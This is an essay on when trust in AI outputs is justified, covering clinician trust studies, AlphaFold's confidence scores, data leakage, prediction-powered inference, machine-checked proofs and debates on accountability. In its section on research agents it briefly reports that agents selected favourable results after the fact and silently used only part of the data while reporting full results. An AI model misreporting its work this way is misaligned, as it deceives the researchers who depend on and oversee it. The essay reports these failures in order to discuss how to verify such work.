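In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with 272 members of the US public. Participants read a few facts about a person, such as age, job and education, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on ten people and then judged 40 more for a bonus of up to $4. After each guess they learned whether they had been right.

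One group worked without a model. The other four saw predictions from a model that was right for exactly 80% of the people. The first of these saw only the predictions, the second also learned at the start that the model was 80% accurate, the third also saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and the fourth also saw its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. To calculate this last figure, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to group people by where the first model tended to go wrong.

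| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following correct predictions | Odds of following wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | baseline | baseline |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times* |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 times | 0.9 times* |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 times | 0.8 times* |

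(An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be chance.)

The overall accuracy figure made people follow the model more, but the increase was apparently about the same whether the model was right or wrong, and their scores hardly changed. This is to be expected, since "80% accurate" doesn't show which fifth of the predictions are wrong. These participants had also already seen in practice how accurate the model was. A stated figure could matter more to someone who never finds out which answers were wrong, such as a radiologist who relies on the X-ray tool's clearances.

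The model's confidence and accuracy for similar people varied from case to case, and both groups who saw these figures scored above the 80% that anyone could have got by copying the model. They scored only three or four percentage points higher than people working without a model, whom the researchers recruited separately, so that comparison was not randomised.

These displays also did harm when they were misleading. The researchers chose the model's eight errors in the main task so that the displays gave a useful warning for four and false reassurance for the other four. When the display gave a warning, people who saw it were less likely to follow the error. When it gave false reassurance, the odds of following the error were 2.8 times as high for people who saw the model's confidence and 1.9 times as high for those who saw its accuracy for similar people.

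*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a paper for physicians that appears to use the same experiment, recommends showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases and describes this as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The detailed results do not support the claim about confident errors. In those cases, people did worse with the accuracy figure than with the prediction alone. They seemed to do slightly better than people who saw the model's confidence, but that difference could be chance. The more general recommendation to give doctors accuracy figures for similar cases is better supported, but the evidence comes from members of the public guessing incomes.

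The same distinction applies to model cards, in which developers summarise how a model performed. A card with a single accuracy figure gives a clinician roughly what the second group got. A card that breaks results down by age, scanner or stage of disease could work more like the figures for similar people, as long as somebody shows the clinician the relevant line when she needs it. If the card lists 30 subgroups and she has two minutes for a patient, she may well remember only the overall accuracy figure.

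### Explanations and wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment on whether explanations help people spot a model's errors, they helped little, even though seeing a model's reasons should make bad ones easier to notice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the 2023 study, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from its unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it.

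Language models can give explanations in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a heat map. In a newer trial in Lahore, also described by Bihorac, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice that a language model gave physicians. One patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead, citing muscle test results that the physicians had never seen. An explanation like this can reveal that the advice is wrong, but only to a reader who checks it against the patient's record.

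The review of AI-assisted decisions found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it for error-prone ones, which is the pattern that Jacovi and Miller's protocol tests for. But explanations also sometimes led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less than junior ones did, which makes sense because they have less to gain from it. Within each group, though, clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were wrong. The ear study had similar results. Professors switched to the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements and senior residents in 84%, but the professors were right in only 42% of the cases in which they kept their own diagnosis.

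Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it enough. The term fits some of these results better than others. A clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may have failed to check it, or may have checked it and lacked the knowledge to see the error. More time would help only the clinician who failed to check.

### The label on the advice

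Experiments on labels reverse Jacovi and Miller's protocol by keeping the advice the same and changing only who appears to have given it. Any change in trust therefore cannot be due to a change in the quality of the advice.

In Reis, Reis and Kunde's experiments (2024), people rated identical medical advice as less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when it was labeled as coming from an AI. This was true even when the label said a human had supervised the AI. Their distrust is somewhat reasonable, since someone who can't judge the advice may have grounds for thinking that physicians are usually more reliable. But those grounds are about physicians and AIs in general, and they can easily be out of date.

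More recent results suggest that labels matter less, at least for physicians. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study, published in October, in which internal medicine faculty rated advice from an AI as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed had given them. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* compared the public's responses to advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. The label accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it.

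*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* seems to suggest the opposite. Licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without knowing whether an AI or an expert had written it. They could not tell the two apart, and they rated the AI's advice as more empathetic in some respects. Yet 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, however, so participants may have liked a piece of advice first and then guessed that an expert had written it.

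Ignoring whether advice is labeled as coming from an AI or a human is better than rejecting good advice because a machine produced it, but it doesn't mean that trust is calibrated. Physicians who accepted every recommendation, good or bad, would also adopt AI and human advice at equal rates. Equal trust would be a mistake if the hospital's AI were much better or much worse than its specialists.

### Can people learn when to trust a system?

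A natural reply to the discouraging results is that most participants were new to the system and might learn when to trust it with some training and feedback on when it was wrong. The ear study shows that clinicians who know the subject can do well with a good system, and Behzad's participants did better with the right information.

Training alone does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from an AI's errors. All 44 physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who received only accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. Since all of them took the course, the trial can't measure how much it helped, and untrained physicians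 might have done worse.

A more basic limitation is that feedback on past cases mostly teaches people how often a system is wrong. It can teach them when the system is wrong only if the errors follow a pattern they can recognise, such as a tool failing on one kind of scan. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the AI had been right, and the participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The researchers had fixed the order of right and wrong recommendations in advance, so the best way to spot a wrong one was to know the right diagnosis. That may have been difficult for the nurses, who don't usually make diagnoses and had 45 seconds per case in one of the two sets.

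Vinas and colleagues showed physicians 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, each labelled by an AI as either highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

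Each physician had less evidence than the design suggests, so this may not be a plain failure to learn. On average, they treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance could shift the difference between the two recovery rates by nearly 30 percentage points either way. A physician who initially believed the AI could therefore have seen equal recovery rates and still reasonably thought the labels meant something. Vinas and colleagues also did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established systems unless they have a strong reason not to.

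The 118 physicians' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so it had no effect. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the correct answer was zero. Effects that large would usually show up among 60 patients. Some physicians may have misread the question and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered, since 68 is close to 70. That is still a dangerous way to judge a drug, because it ignores the patients who would have recovered without it.

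Following the AI's advice also made it harder for the physicians to learn what would have happened if they had ignored it. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had almost nobody to compare the treated ones with. The problem is worse for doctors using a real system, because they see outcomes late or not at all and can't ethically withhold a treatment just to check the software.

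## How do scientists establish that they may rely on a machine-learning result?

Unlike doctors, scientists can often run an experiment just to check whether a prediction was right, but they don't always do so. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, points out that trust in AI-based measuring tools often rests on an institution's reputation, earlier use or reported performance figures. Scientists can do better by having a system predict answers that nobody has published yet, auditing the study that reports its accuracy, correcting its average error with a small sample, or checking the output itself.

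### Blind prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict shapes that experimenters have recently worked out but not yet made public. Because the answers are secret, teams can't fit their models to them or pick test cases that favor their models.

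AlphaFold2, a neural network from DeepMind, won the 2020 contest, CASP14, by a wide margin. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) To get the error for one protein, assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one, measure the distance *d* between the two positions of each amino acid, and calculate

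√(average of *d*²)

over the 95% of amino acids that fit best. A prediction can therefore score well even if one amino acid in 20 is badly out of place.

The contest covered 87 protein domains, which are sections that fold more or less independently. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold2 on 3,144 whole chains whose structures experimenters had published after its training data ended, leaving out chains that closely resembled a training example. The median error on these chains was 1.46 ångströms. These results give a biologist good reason to expect a similar error for another protein of the same kind. They are weaker evidence about proteins whose structures are hard to determine experimentally, since a protein can enter the contest only if somebody has solved its structure.

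### AlphaFold2's confidence score

A biologist usually cares about one protein, or part of one, so a median over many proteins is of limited use to her. AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances around it would match an experimental structure. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the actual match averaged only about one point below the score. The gap varied a good deal between chains, and the correlation between score and actual match was 0.76.

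Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with structures from X-ray crystallography.

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Amino acids off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The score is clearly informative, but a tenth of the amino acids in the highest-confidence band were still more than 2 ångströms out of place. By comparison, when experimenters crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the structures typically differed by 0.3 ångströms. Some of AlphaFold2's larger errors arise because it predicts each part of a protein correctly but places the parts wrongly relative to one another. The confidence score does not cover these errors, and AlphaFold2 reports a separate measure for them.

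Terwilliger and colleagues also examined side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Even where AlphaFold2's confidence was at least moderate, 7% of its side chains clearly contradicted the experimental data, compared with 2% for a second crystal structure of the same protein. The rate was also 7% for the amino acids that the original papers had singled out for discussion. This rate is tolerable for comparing the overall shapes of two distantly related proteins, but it may not be for someone designing a drug to fit a particular pocket, who needs a different trust contract with its own evidence.

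Experimental structures contain errors too. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes a comparison of AlphaFold2's models with the published structures of 904 human proteins. Those structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which studies proteins in solution. AlphaFold2's model scored significantly better in 30% of cases and worse in 2%. The three reviewers work for Google DeepMind, but other researchers made the comparison.

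Biologists can also use a prediction in a way that tests it. X-ray crystallography records only part of the information needed to reconstruct a structure, and researchers can fill the gap with a guess at the shape if the guess is close. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that AlphaFold2's predictions worked as the guess for 208 of 215 structures that experimenters had solved by other means. A poor guess would usually have failed. Drug discovery often has no such test, and according to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, most scientists who use AlphaFold take its structures at face value.

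They then depend heavily on the confidence score, which can mislead them about unusual proteins. In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) scrambled a repetitive stretch of a human protein into a meaningless sequence of 20 amino acids and repeated it ten times. AlphaFold2 folded it into a neat coil with an average score of 90.3, higher than the 77.6 it gave the natural version. The coil had negative charges stacked inside it, which would repel one another. On a set of 78 artificial repeats, AlphaFold2 predicted 16 such coils with scores above 80, and its successor AlphaFold3 predicted two.

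Similar errors occur in predictions for natural proteins, whose structures scientists need more than those of scrambled ones. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) examined AlphaFold2's predictions for whole organisms and found implausible coils and extremely long helices. These types of error often receive scores above 70.

Proteins that switch between two shapes cause a different problem. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins, most of which had probably been in the training data. Together, the versions found both shapes for 32 of them. For seven proteins outside the training data, they found both shapes for only one. With the most successful method, 30% of all predictions matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70%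 of the most confident predictions, so choosing among the most confident predictions would have been worse than choosing at random. According to a review from January, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, newer models still tend to predict only one shape.

### Data leakage

In most studies, the researchers hold all the data themselves, with no contest organiser to keep the answers secret. They train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. If information from the test part gets into training, which machine-learning researchers call leakage, the model gets a score that it could not achieve on new cases.

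Suppose a team has ten images from each of 100 patients, half of whom are ill. It trains a model on a random 80% of the images and tests it on the rest. Almost every patient will then have images in both sets. A model that learned to recognise each patient, and nothing about the disease, could score nearly 100% on the test and 50% on new patients. Splitting the data by patient instead of by image prevents this. Malaria researchers have often neglected to do so. *MalariaNet* describes a widely used collection of 27,558 blood-cell images that researchers usually split at random by cell, although the images came from only about 200 patients' slides.

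Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight kinds of leakage.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
| Processing before the split | They fill in missing values using the whole dataset |
| Selection before the split | They choose which measurements to use by looking at all patients |
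| Duplicates | The same scan is in both sets |
| Illegitimate information | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Data from the future | The test cases are older than the training cases |
| Related cases | Both sets contain images of the same patient |
| Unrepresentative test cases | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases |

Choosing measurements before splitting the data into training and test sets can make pure noise seem predictive. If researchers take 10,000 yes-or-no measurements of 20 patients, none related to their disease, about 13 will match the diagnosis in at least 17 patients by chance. If the researchers pick one of these and only then split the patients, it will probably do well on the test set too, because they used the test patients to choose it.

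The last kind in the table extends the term beyond its usual meaning. Kapoor and Narayanan would include the pneumonia networks that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, but other researchers would call that distribution shift.

Reviews compiled by 2023 had identified leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an AI as Normal Technology article by the list's compilers, calls a total of about 650 a vast underestimate. That is plausible, since researchers in most fields have not looked for leakage systematically. But the list can't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it includes only reviews that found errors. Even among those reviews, the rate ranged from 18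 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

Newer reviews' findings are just as varied. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, published in March 2026, found that in 25 of 40 studies, researchers had processed the whole dataset or chosen which measurements to use before splitting the data. A month later, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. Those ratings may be too generous because they were based on what the papers reported.

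Four papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code and data and found leakage in all four, which nobody could have found by reading the papers. One team, for example, had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

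Leakage can raise scores considerably. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from the brain's electrical activity. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for methods with leakage and 86% for those without. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so *Chasing Shadows* (2025) provides cleaner evidence with an experiment that added a fifth of the test cases to the training data of a model that looks for security flaws in software. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

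Scientists no longer have reason to believe a reported score if an audit finds leakage, though the claim behind it may still be true. If the audit finds none, they have reason to treat the score as a fair estimate for data like those in the study, but they still need external validation before relying on it elsewhere. Checklists can help researchers find their own mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's has 21 questions, and *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024) describes a broader set of 32 recommendations from 19 researchers. Outsiders can verify the checklist answers only if they can rerun the analysis.

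### Prediction-powered inference

When scientists need an average over many cases rather than a correct prediction for each one, they can use a model they have little reason to trust, as long as they measure its average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023).

Suppose ecologists want to know how much of a forest loggers have cleared. A model classifies satellite images of 100,000 plots and labels 30% of them as cleared. The ecologists visit 500 plots chosen at random. They find 35 cleared plots that the model missed and 15 standing ones that it wrongly labelled as cleared, so the true number is higher than the model's by 20 in 500, or 0.04. The corrected estimate is

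average prediction on all plots + average of (truth − prediction) on the visited plots,

which is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34.

The uncertainty has two sources. If the predictions have variance *v* over *N* plots, and the errors (truth − prediction) have variance *w* over *n* visited plots, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(*v* / *N* + *w* / *n*).

Here *v* is 0.21 and *w* is about 0.098, which gives an interval of about 0.028 either way.

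| What the ecologists use | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions alone | 0.30 | 0.297 to 0.303 |
| The 500 visits alone | 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| Both, with the correction | 0.34 | 0.31 to 0.37 |

The first interval is extremely narrow and probably wrong, because it accounts for chance in which plots the model was given but not for the model's mistakes. The last interval is a third narrower than the one from the visits alone. Without the model, the ecologists would have to visit about 1,130 plots to get an interval that narrow.

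The interval is valid however poor the model is because the predictions cancel out. The formula adds the average prediction and then subtracts it again as part of the error, which leaves the average truth:

E[prediction] + E[truth − prediction] = E[truth].

If each prediction were a coin toss, the predictions would average 0.50. Researchers would find from the visits that this was about 0.16 too high, and correcting for it would still give an estimate close to 0.34. But the errors found on the visits would vary much more, widening the interval to about 0.06 either way, which is wider than if the researchers ignored the model. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving poor predictions less weight.

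The guarantee depends on the visits, not the model. The ecologists must choose the plots at random, visit enough of them and correctly record what they find. If they visit only plots near roads, where loggers work first, the correction may be wrong for the rest of the forest. They must also keep the visited plots out of the training data, or leakage will make the model's errors look smaller than they are.

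These conditions would be hard to meet for AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures. The experimental structures are far from a random sample of proteins. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* reports that the proteins that behave well in experiments are largely the ones AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. An average error calculated from the experimental structures would probably underestimate the error in the other predictions.

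Even when the conditions hold, the method justifies belief only in the average. The model in the example was wrong about one visited plot in ten, so a ranger who wants to know whether a particular plot is still forested has to visit it.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, scientists can sometimes check an output completely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

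The proof was too long for any person to read, but checking it did not require that. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These checks confirmed both the original proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

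Scientists can believe the result without trusting Claude, because Lean checks the proof and would have rejected it if it were faulty. Claude's accuracy on other problems, its training data and the way it found the argument don't affect whether the steps are valid, and neither does the number of faulty proofs it may have produced first. The proof is therefore no reason to believe what Claude writes about a patient's headache.

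Mathematicians still have to trust the checker. Lean's core is a fairly small program that accepts or rejects each step, and an error in it could let an invalid proof through. Running separately written checkers makes this much less likely, because they would all have to make the same mistake. Someone also has to confirm that the proof assumes only the usual axioms of mathematics, and Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

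The other thing to trust is the formal statement, since Lean can't tell whether a statement means what mathematicians intend. The Riemann hypothesis says that a certain function equals zero only on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The simplest definition of the function is an infinite sum,

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …,

which works only in a region where the function is never zero. If someone carelessly stated the hypothesis for that region alone, it would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Fortunately, these are far shorter than the proof.

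Most empirical science has no equivalent of a proof checker. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but finding out whether a protein folds into a particular shape takes an experiment. A computer could check every calculation in a drug trial and still miss that a nurse had mixed up the samples. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) gives an example from the study of knots, in which neural networks found patterns that suggested conjectures and mathematicians then proved them. Because the conjectures were proved, it did not matter that nobody could follow the networks' reasoning. Mo argues that fields without proofs need some other kind of check.

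### Research by AI agents

The need for verification is growing because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now form hypotheses, run experiments and write papers. Mo describes a "verification gap" between how much science produces and how much people can verify, and calculates that it could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years. The calculation is weak because it extrapolates from the length of task that agents can complete, which doesn't measure how much there is to check, and assumes that people get no better at checking. But the problem doesn't depend on the figure, since a reviewer can't follow an agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight.

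She cannot rely on the finished paper either. Mo describes a study in which Luo and colleagues examined two systems that automate research and found, among other faults, leakage and a tendency to select favourable results afterwards. They needed the code and logs to detect these faults. *Beyond Execution* (2026) identifies a related failure, in which an agent's program runs normally but silently breaks the rules of the experiment. For instance, an agent short of computing time might use only a fraction of the data and report the result as if it had used all of it.

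Mo wants research software to record everything agents do and people to focus on what matters most. Automated checks would cover all the work, people would inspect random samples and anything the checks flagged, and high-stakes claims would get a full human review.

Random samples can show how common errors are, but they are a poor way to find the errors themselves. In one of Mo's examples, an AI suggests 10,000 chemical compounds, and 1% of the suggestions exploit quirks in the data instead of real biology. If a chemist who could recognise these inspected 50 compounds at random, she would have a 61% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, she would need to inspect about 300 without finding any to conclude that the rate was below 1%. Even then, the laboratory will want to make the compounds with the best predicted scores, and some of them may have scored well because of the quirks. She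 would do better to draw part of her sample from the highest-scoring compounds.

An alternative is to have AI do the checking. *ReproRepo* (2026) had agents look for obstacles to reproducing 1,149 machine-learning papers and scored them against 7,553 problems that people had reported. The agents found reported problems in most of the papers but often could not locate them exactly. Their findings are already useful to a human reviewer who has time to follow up.

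Mo objects that if people can't trust AI-generated science without verification, they can't trust AI-generated verification either, and that the regress ends only in human judgement. The Riemann proof is a partial counterexample, because its regress ended in a small program and a short statement. In empirical work, prediction-powered inference can also limit the regress. If an AI reviewer judged 10,000 experiments, people could carefully recheck a few hundred at random and use the results to correct the AI's estimate of how many were faulty, without trusting the AI. The corrected estimate would not show which experiments to believe, and it would be wrong if people missed the same faults as the AI.

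For now, many researchers check AI output piece by piece. Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to think aloud while they used AI tools to find and summarise literature. Eight repeatedly verified details such as names, dates and citations by hand. Eleven had to keep re-establishing their trust in the tools by checking again. Ten used AI only for tasks where mistakes would do little harm.

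All 15 participants also used signs of credibility such as a familiar author or a respected journal. These are reasonable guides to a cited paper's quality, but they don't show that the tool summarised it correctly. One participant had seen a tool cite a paper that was probably real but unrelated to the subject. A reader can catch this error only by knowing the literature or opening the paper.

Checking a citation takes a few minutes, whereas repeating an agent's week of experiments could take a person months. Checking also requires expertise that a newcomer doesn't have yet. An associate professor in the study worried that students would not know whether the information applied to their problem. Most participants had learned to do research before these tools became common, so they could at least compare the output with their own experience.

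## Must someone answer for a system before trust in it is justified?

When scientists can't check an AI system's output themselves, they depend on somebody who can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes reliance on others as pervasive, though the Royal Society of London took the motto "Nullius in verba", roughly "take no one's word for it". A physicist who uses a colleague's measurements takes the colleague's word for them. If the colleague made them up, other physicists can demand an explanation and end his career.

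Because an AI system has no career to lose, some philosophers argue that a person must answer for it before anyone can justifiably trust its results. Others disagree. Under the definition of accountability that Gautam and Choi use, particular people must explain and justify a system's effects to an identifiable body, which may be able to correct or punish them.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI breaks the arrangement that makes it acceptable for scientists to depend on one another. (Social epistemology is the study of how people gain knowledge from and with each other.) Her argument has four premises:

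1. Scientists depend on work that they cannot check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust people who can take responsibility for the work.
3. An AI system cannot take responsibility for anything.
4. Nobody understands an opaque AI system well enough to take full responsibility for it.

Therefore, when scientists depend on such a system, neither the system nor any person can supply the trust required by the second premise.

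The first premise describes ordinary teamwork. A doctor who runs a drug trial may be unable to check the statistician's model, and the statistician can't read the biopsies.

The second comes from work that the philosopher John Hardwig began in 1985. Colleagues can fake data, cut corners or steal ideas, so scientists need some confidence in their honesty as well as their skill. Scientists also make value judgements on each other's behalf when they accept more of one kind of risk to reduce another. They control this trust through training, peer review and records that let someone check the work later, but these can't replace trust altogether, because somebody has to trust the reviewers.

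The third premise would not be a problem by itself, since microscopes can't take responsibility either. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers rather than the bridge. Similarly, a biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it.

AI differs on the fourth premise. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if human beings could never know everything that bears on its result. Koskinen argues that many AI systems are essentially opaque even to their developers, so nobody can fill the role that the designer fills for a microscope. She gives the example of a small, psychedelic-looking patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. The researchers who designed the patch were not entirely sure why it worked. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might miss a less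 obvious error.

Koskinen concludes that the best available account of why scientists may depend on each other does not cover their current reliance on AI, though she does not conclude that they should stop using it. Her argument applies when scientists rely on a classifier's labels for a million images that nobody will look at, but not when a model only suggests a hypothesis that they then justify by other means.

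### Does responsibility require full understanding?

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) accepts that science needs trust between people but rejects the fourth premise. He thinks Koskinen assumes that taking responsibility for a system requires understanding everything that leads to its outputs. He proposes a weaker requirement, under which people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably and follows accepted procedures.

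Peters supports this with two examples. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old causes, even though they don't fully understand why he does things and his brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers are also opaque, to themselves and to others. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions, not even the researcher. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard would let developers disown a system's failures by pointing out that it is opaque.

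The child example is the weaker of the two. A father can pay for a window that his son broke, but he can't vouch for the boy's account of who else was in the room. Science needs people who can vouch for results. Koskinen draws much the same distinction in a 2024 response, which Peters quotes at length in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). She holds that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for tools whose results they cannot vouch for. That seems a good answer to the worry about excuses.

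The example of the researcher is harder to answer, and others have used it too. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which concerns military systems, argues that trust has never required transparency, because we trust other people, who are opaque. Koskinen replies that scientists give public reasons that others can examine, rather than asking colleagues to accept whatever went on in their heads. These reasons need not resemble the thinking that led to the conclusion. A chemist might think of a structure in a dream and then present measurements that support it. If a classifier's output is the only evidence for a claim, there may be no such reasons to give. Software that explains the classifier can only describe, more or less accurately, how it reached its answer.

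In his rejoinder, Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the plaques she saw, describes her training on thousands of scans, and reports that all her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. If these are good public reasons, developers can offer similar ones for an opaque model by mapping the features it used, describing its training, and reporting its accuracy. They can also test whether the map is right, for example by hiding the highlighted features and checking whether performance falls.

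The neuroradiologist's reasons differ in kind, though. A colleague who looks where she points can see the plaques and judge the diagnosis without trusting her. A map of what a model used lets people do the same only if it leads them to something they can recognise as evidence. Her training and past accuracy are reasons to believe her when nobody can check the scan, and a model can have an equally good record. So Peters is right that people and models are alike in this respect, but the similarity depends mostly on track records, and explanations add less than he suggests.

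Value judgements are harder to answer for. Suppose researchers use a neural network to label 100,000 records of falls in hospital as preventable or not. Human reviewers could write down a rule for patients who fell after refusing help, and defend it if someone objected. The network learned from earlier labels, and nobody decided how it should treat these patients. The researchers can still find 500 such records, see how the network labels them, and take responsibility for accepting or correcting the pattern. They can do this for every question they think to ask, but nobody can answer for how the network treats cases that nobody thought about. Human reviewers usually leave fewer such cases, because a reviewer who meets a strange one can raise it.

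This fits Peters's suggestion that responsibility comes in degrees, but his own standard is demanding. He wants developers to make sure that their models are accurate, validated by experts, designed with scientists' help, and monitored, and that explanations of their outputs are sufficiently faithful. He concedes that current explanation methods may still need much improvement. His reply shows that justified trust in opaque AI is possible in science, but many systems that scientists already use would probably fail his test.

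### Trusting the testers

Ortmann (2025) argues for a weaker requirement in *Of opaque oracles*. In Ortmann's view, scientists who rely on an opaque system need compelling experimental evidence that it is reliable in the relevant context, and trustworthy researchers who carried out the tests properly. They don't need to trust the system itself, or to trust anyone to understand it. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, which predicted secret protein structures very accurately in the CASP contest.

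This still requires trust, but in different people. A biologist who relies on AlphaFold2's result in CASP trusts the experimenters to have worked out the structures correctly, the organisers to have kept them secret, and the assessors to have measured the errors honestly. They can all understand and explain what they did, and they could lose their reputations if they cheated. Koskinen had criticised Durán and Formanek's reliabilism for ignoring who takes responsibility. Ortmann's version avoids this gap because it replaces a person who understands the system with one who understands the test.

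That is a good answer to Koskinen for proteins like those in the contest, but a less complete one for others. The assessors can answer for AlphaFold2's error on the structures they examined, but not for its error on a scrambled protein or one that switches between shapes. No assessor has vouched for applying the contest's result to an unusual protein, so a biologist who does this has to answer for it herself.

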